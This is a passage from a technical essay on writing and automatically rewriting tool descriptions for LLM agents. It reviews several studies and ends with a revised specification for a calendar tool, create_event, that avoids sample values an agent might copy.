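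ToolObserver has a partial safeguard against this. *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) introduced it for tools with little or no documentation. An agent tries the tools on real tasks, and an editor model writes descriptions based on what happened. When many tasks share the same tools, the editor analyses the tasks in batches of ten, then merges the results and discards patterns that appear in only one or two of the analyses, so a detail from a single odd case should disappear.

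When the researchers replaced the tools' names with generic ones and removed all other documentation, GPT-5 completed 80% of tasks with ToolObserver's descriptions and 44% with those from Play2Prompt, which tests each tool separately. In this part of the study, though, ToolObserver had no batches to merge, because it wrote each description while working on a single request and used it only for that request. This is harmless as long as nobody saves the description for other users.

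In a chess experiment that used the merging step, the agent had to choose among four unlabelled tools that suggest moves. Each tool was strong in one phase of the game and played at random in the others. GPT-5 chose the right tool 23.5% of the time without documentation, 40.1% with ToolObserver's descriptions and 64.4% with accurate ones. ToolObserver's description of the opening specialist recommends it for simplified positions, "especially endgames", where it plays at random. Merging can remove a quirk of one batch, but not a mistake that many batches share.

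Play2Prompt's chess descriptions have a different fault. Its example for the late-endgame specialist shows the starting position, with all 32 pieces on the board. The input format is correct, but the tool is useless in that position. Hallinan and colleagues didn't test whether this misled the agent.

Some systems avoid past cases altogether. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) trains a model to improve a new tool's description from its schema alone. Such a description can't favour the tool's past cases, but any sample values in it would come from the model, and models tend to produce common ones. The instructions for completing tool documentation in *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) ask a model to include examples of valid values, and allow it to generate a sample value where a default is missing. An agent could then mistake the generated value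 for the tool's default.

To reduce these risks, a developer could build on VGCO, which already lets its editors make edits such as "abstracting hardcoded values", and make this edit compulsory by having a program replace any value that also appears in a failed request. The validation set should include open requests with several acceptable answers, and a swap test on the finished description would reveal any sample value that still affects the agent. Fewer rounds of editing may also help. Zhou and colleagues found that a single rewrite produced most of the improvement, and each further round could add details of old cases to the text.

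Better text also changes which tool an agent picks. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that among servers with equivalent functions, agents chose one whose descriptions met the paper's quality standard 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. A company that rewrites its tool descriptions one by one could therefore divert requests to whichever tools it improved first. Zhou and colleagues also found that descriptions tuned for a fixed list of tools helped much less when the agent had to search a large collection, so rewritten descriptions need to be retested when the surrounding tools change.

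### A revised description of `create_event`

The developer of the calendar tool can combine several of these remedies. The new version requires a server that can store each user's usual meeting length.

```
create_event
Adds an event to the user's own calendar. Does not contact anyone.
Returns the saved event, including its length and visibility.

Required arguments:
  title              text, a few words based on the request
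  start              local date and time: year-month-day, then T,
                     then hours and minutes on the 24-hour clock

Optional arguments:
  duration_minutes   whole number of minutes. Include it if the user
                     or an earlier result indicates a length.
                     Otherwise the user's usual length applies.
  visibility         "private" or "public". Include it if the user
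                     indicates who may see the event. Otherwise the
                     event is private.

After the call, tell the user the event's length and visibility.
```

The new text omits the sample call because the tool is simple enough to describe in words. The call was useful only for showing the format of the start time, which the new text describes without a date or hour that an agent could copy.

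Length and visibility are now optional, so an agent with no information about them doesn't have to invent a value. The word "indicates" covers requests such as "block out the whole morning", which imply a length without stating one. Visibility defaults to private to expose fewer meetings, even though some will be hidden as a result. A company that needs open calendars could reasonably choose the opposite default, but it should set that as a policy and not through a sample value. "Private" is also now first in the list, in case the order influences the agent's choice.

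The line about not contacting anyone makes it clear to the agent that creating an event sends no invitations. Documentation writers should also remove the sample workflow that ends with `send_invitation`, and they can add to that tool's description that the agent should use it only when the user wants to invite someone.

Reporting an event's length and visibility lets the user correct a default that doesn't fit, such as half an hour for a planning workshop. But the returned values enter the prompt and could influence the next event in the same session, so the developer should test requests for several events in a row.

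The description gives no minimum or maximum length, because those would add two more numbers to every prompt. The server can enforce the limits and explain them in an error message, which only agents that break a limit will see.

For OpenAI's strict mode, the schema would allow null for the two optional arguments, and the description would tell the agent to use null instead of leaving them out. A company that runs an agent but not the calendar server can't make the arguments optional on the server, but it can give the agent its own version of the tool, which uses this description and adds any missing values before forwarding the call to the server.

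The new wording could make an agent leave out a length that the user did give, so the developer should test it with requests that specify values, such as "Put a private 50-minute call with Dana on Tuesday at 2 pm", as well as requests that leave them open. If agents often drop the 50 minutes, the instruction to omit values is too strong.
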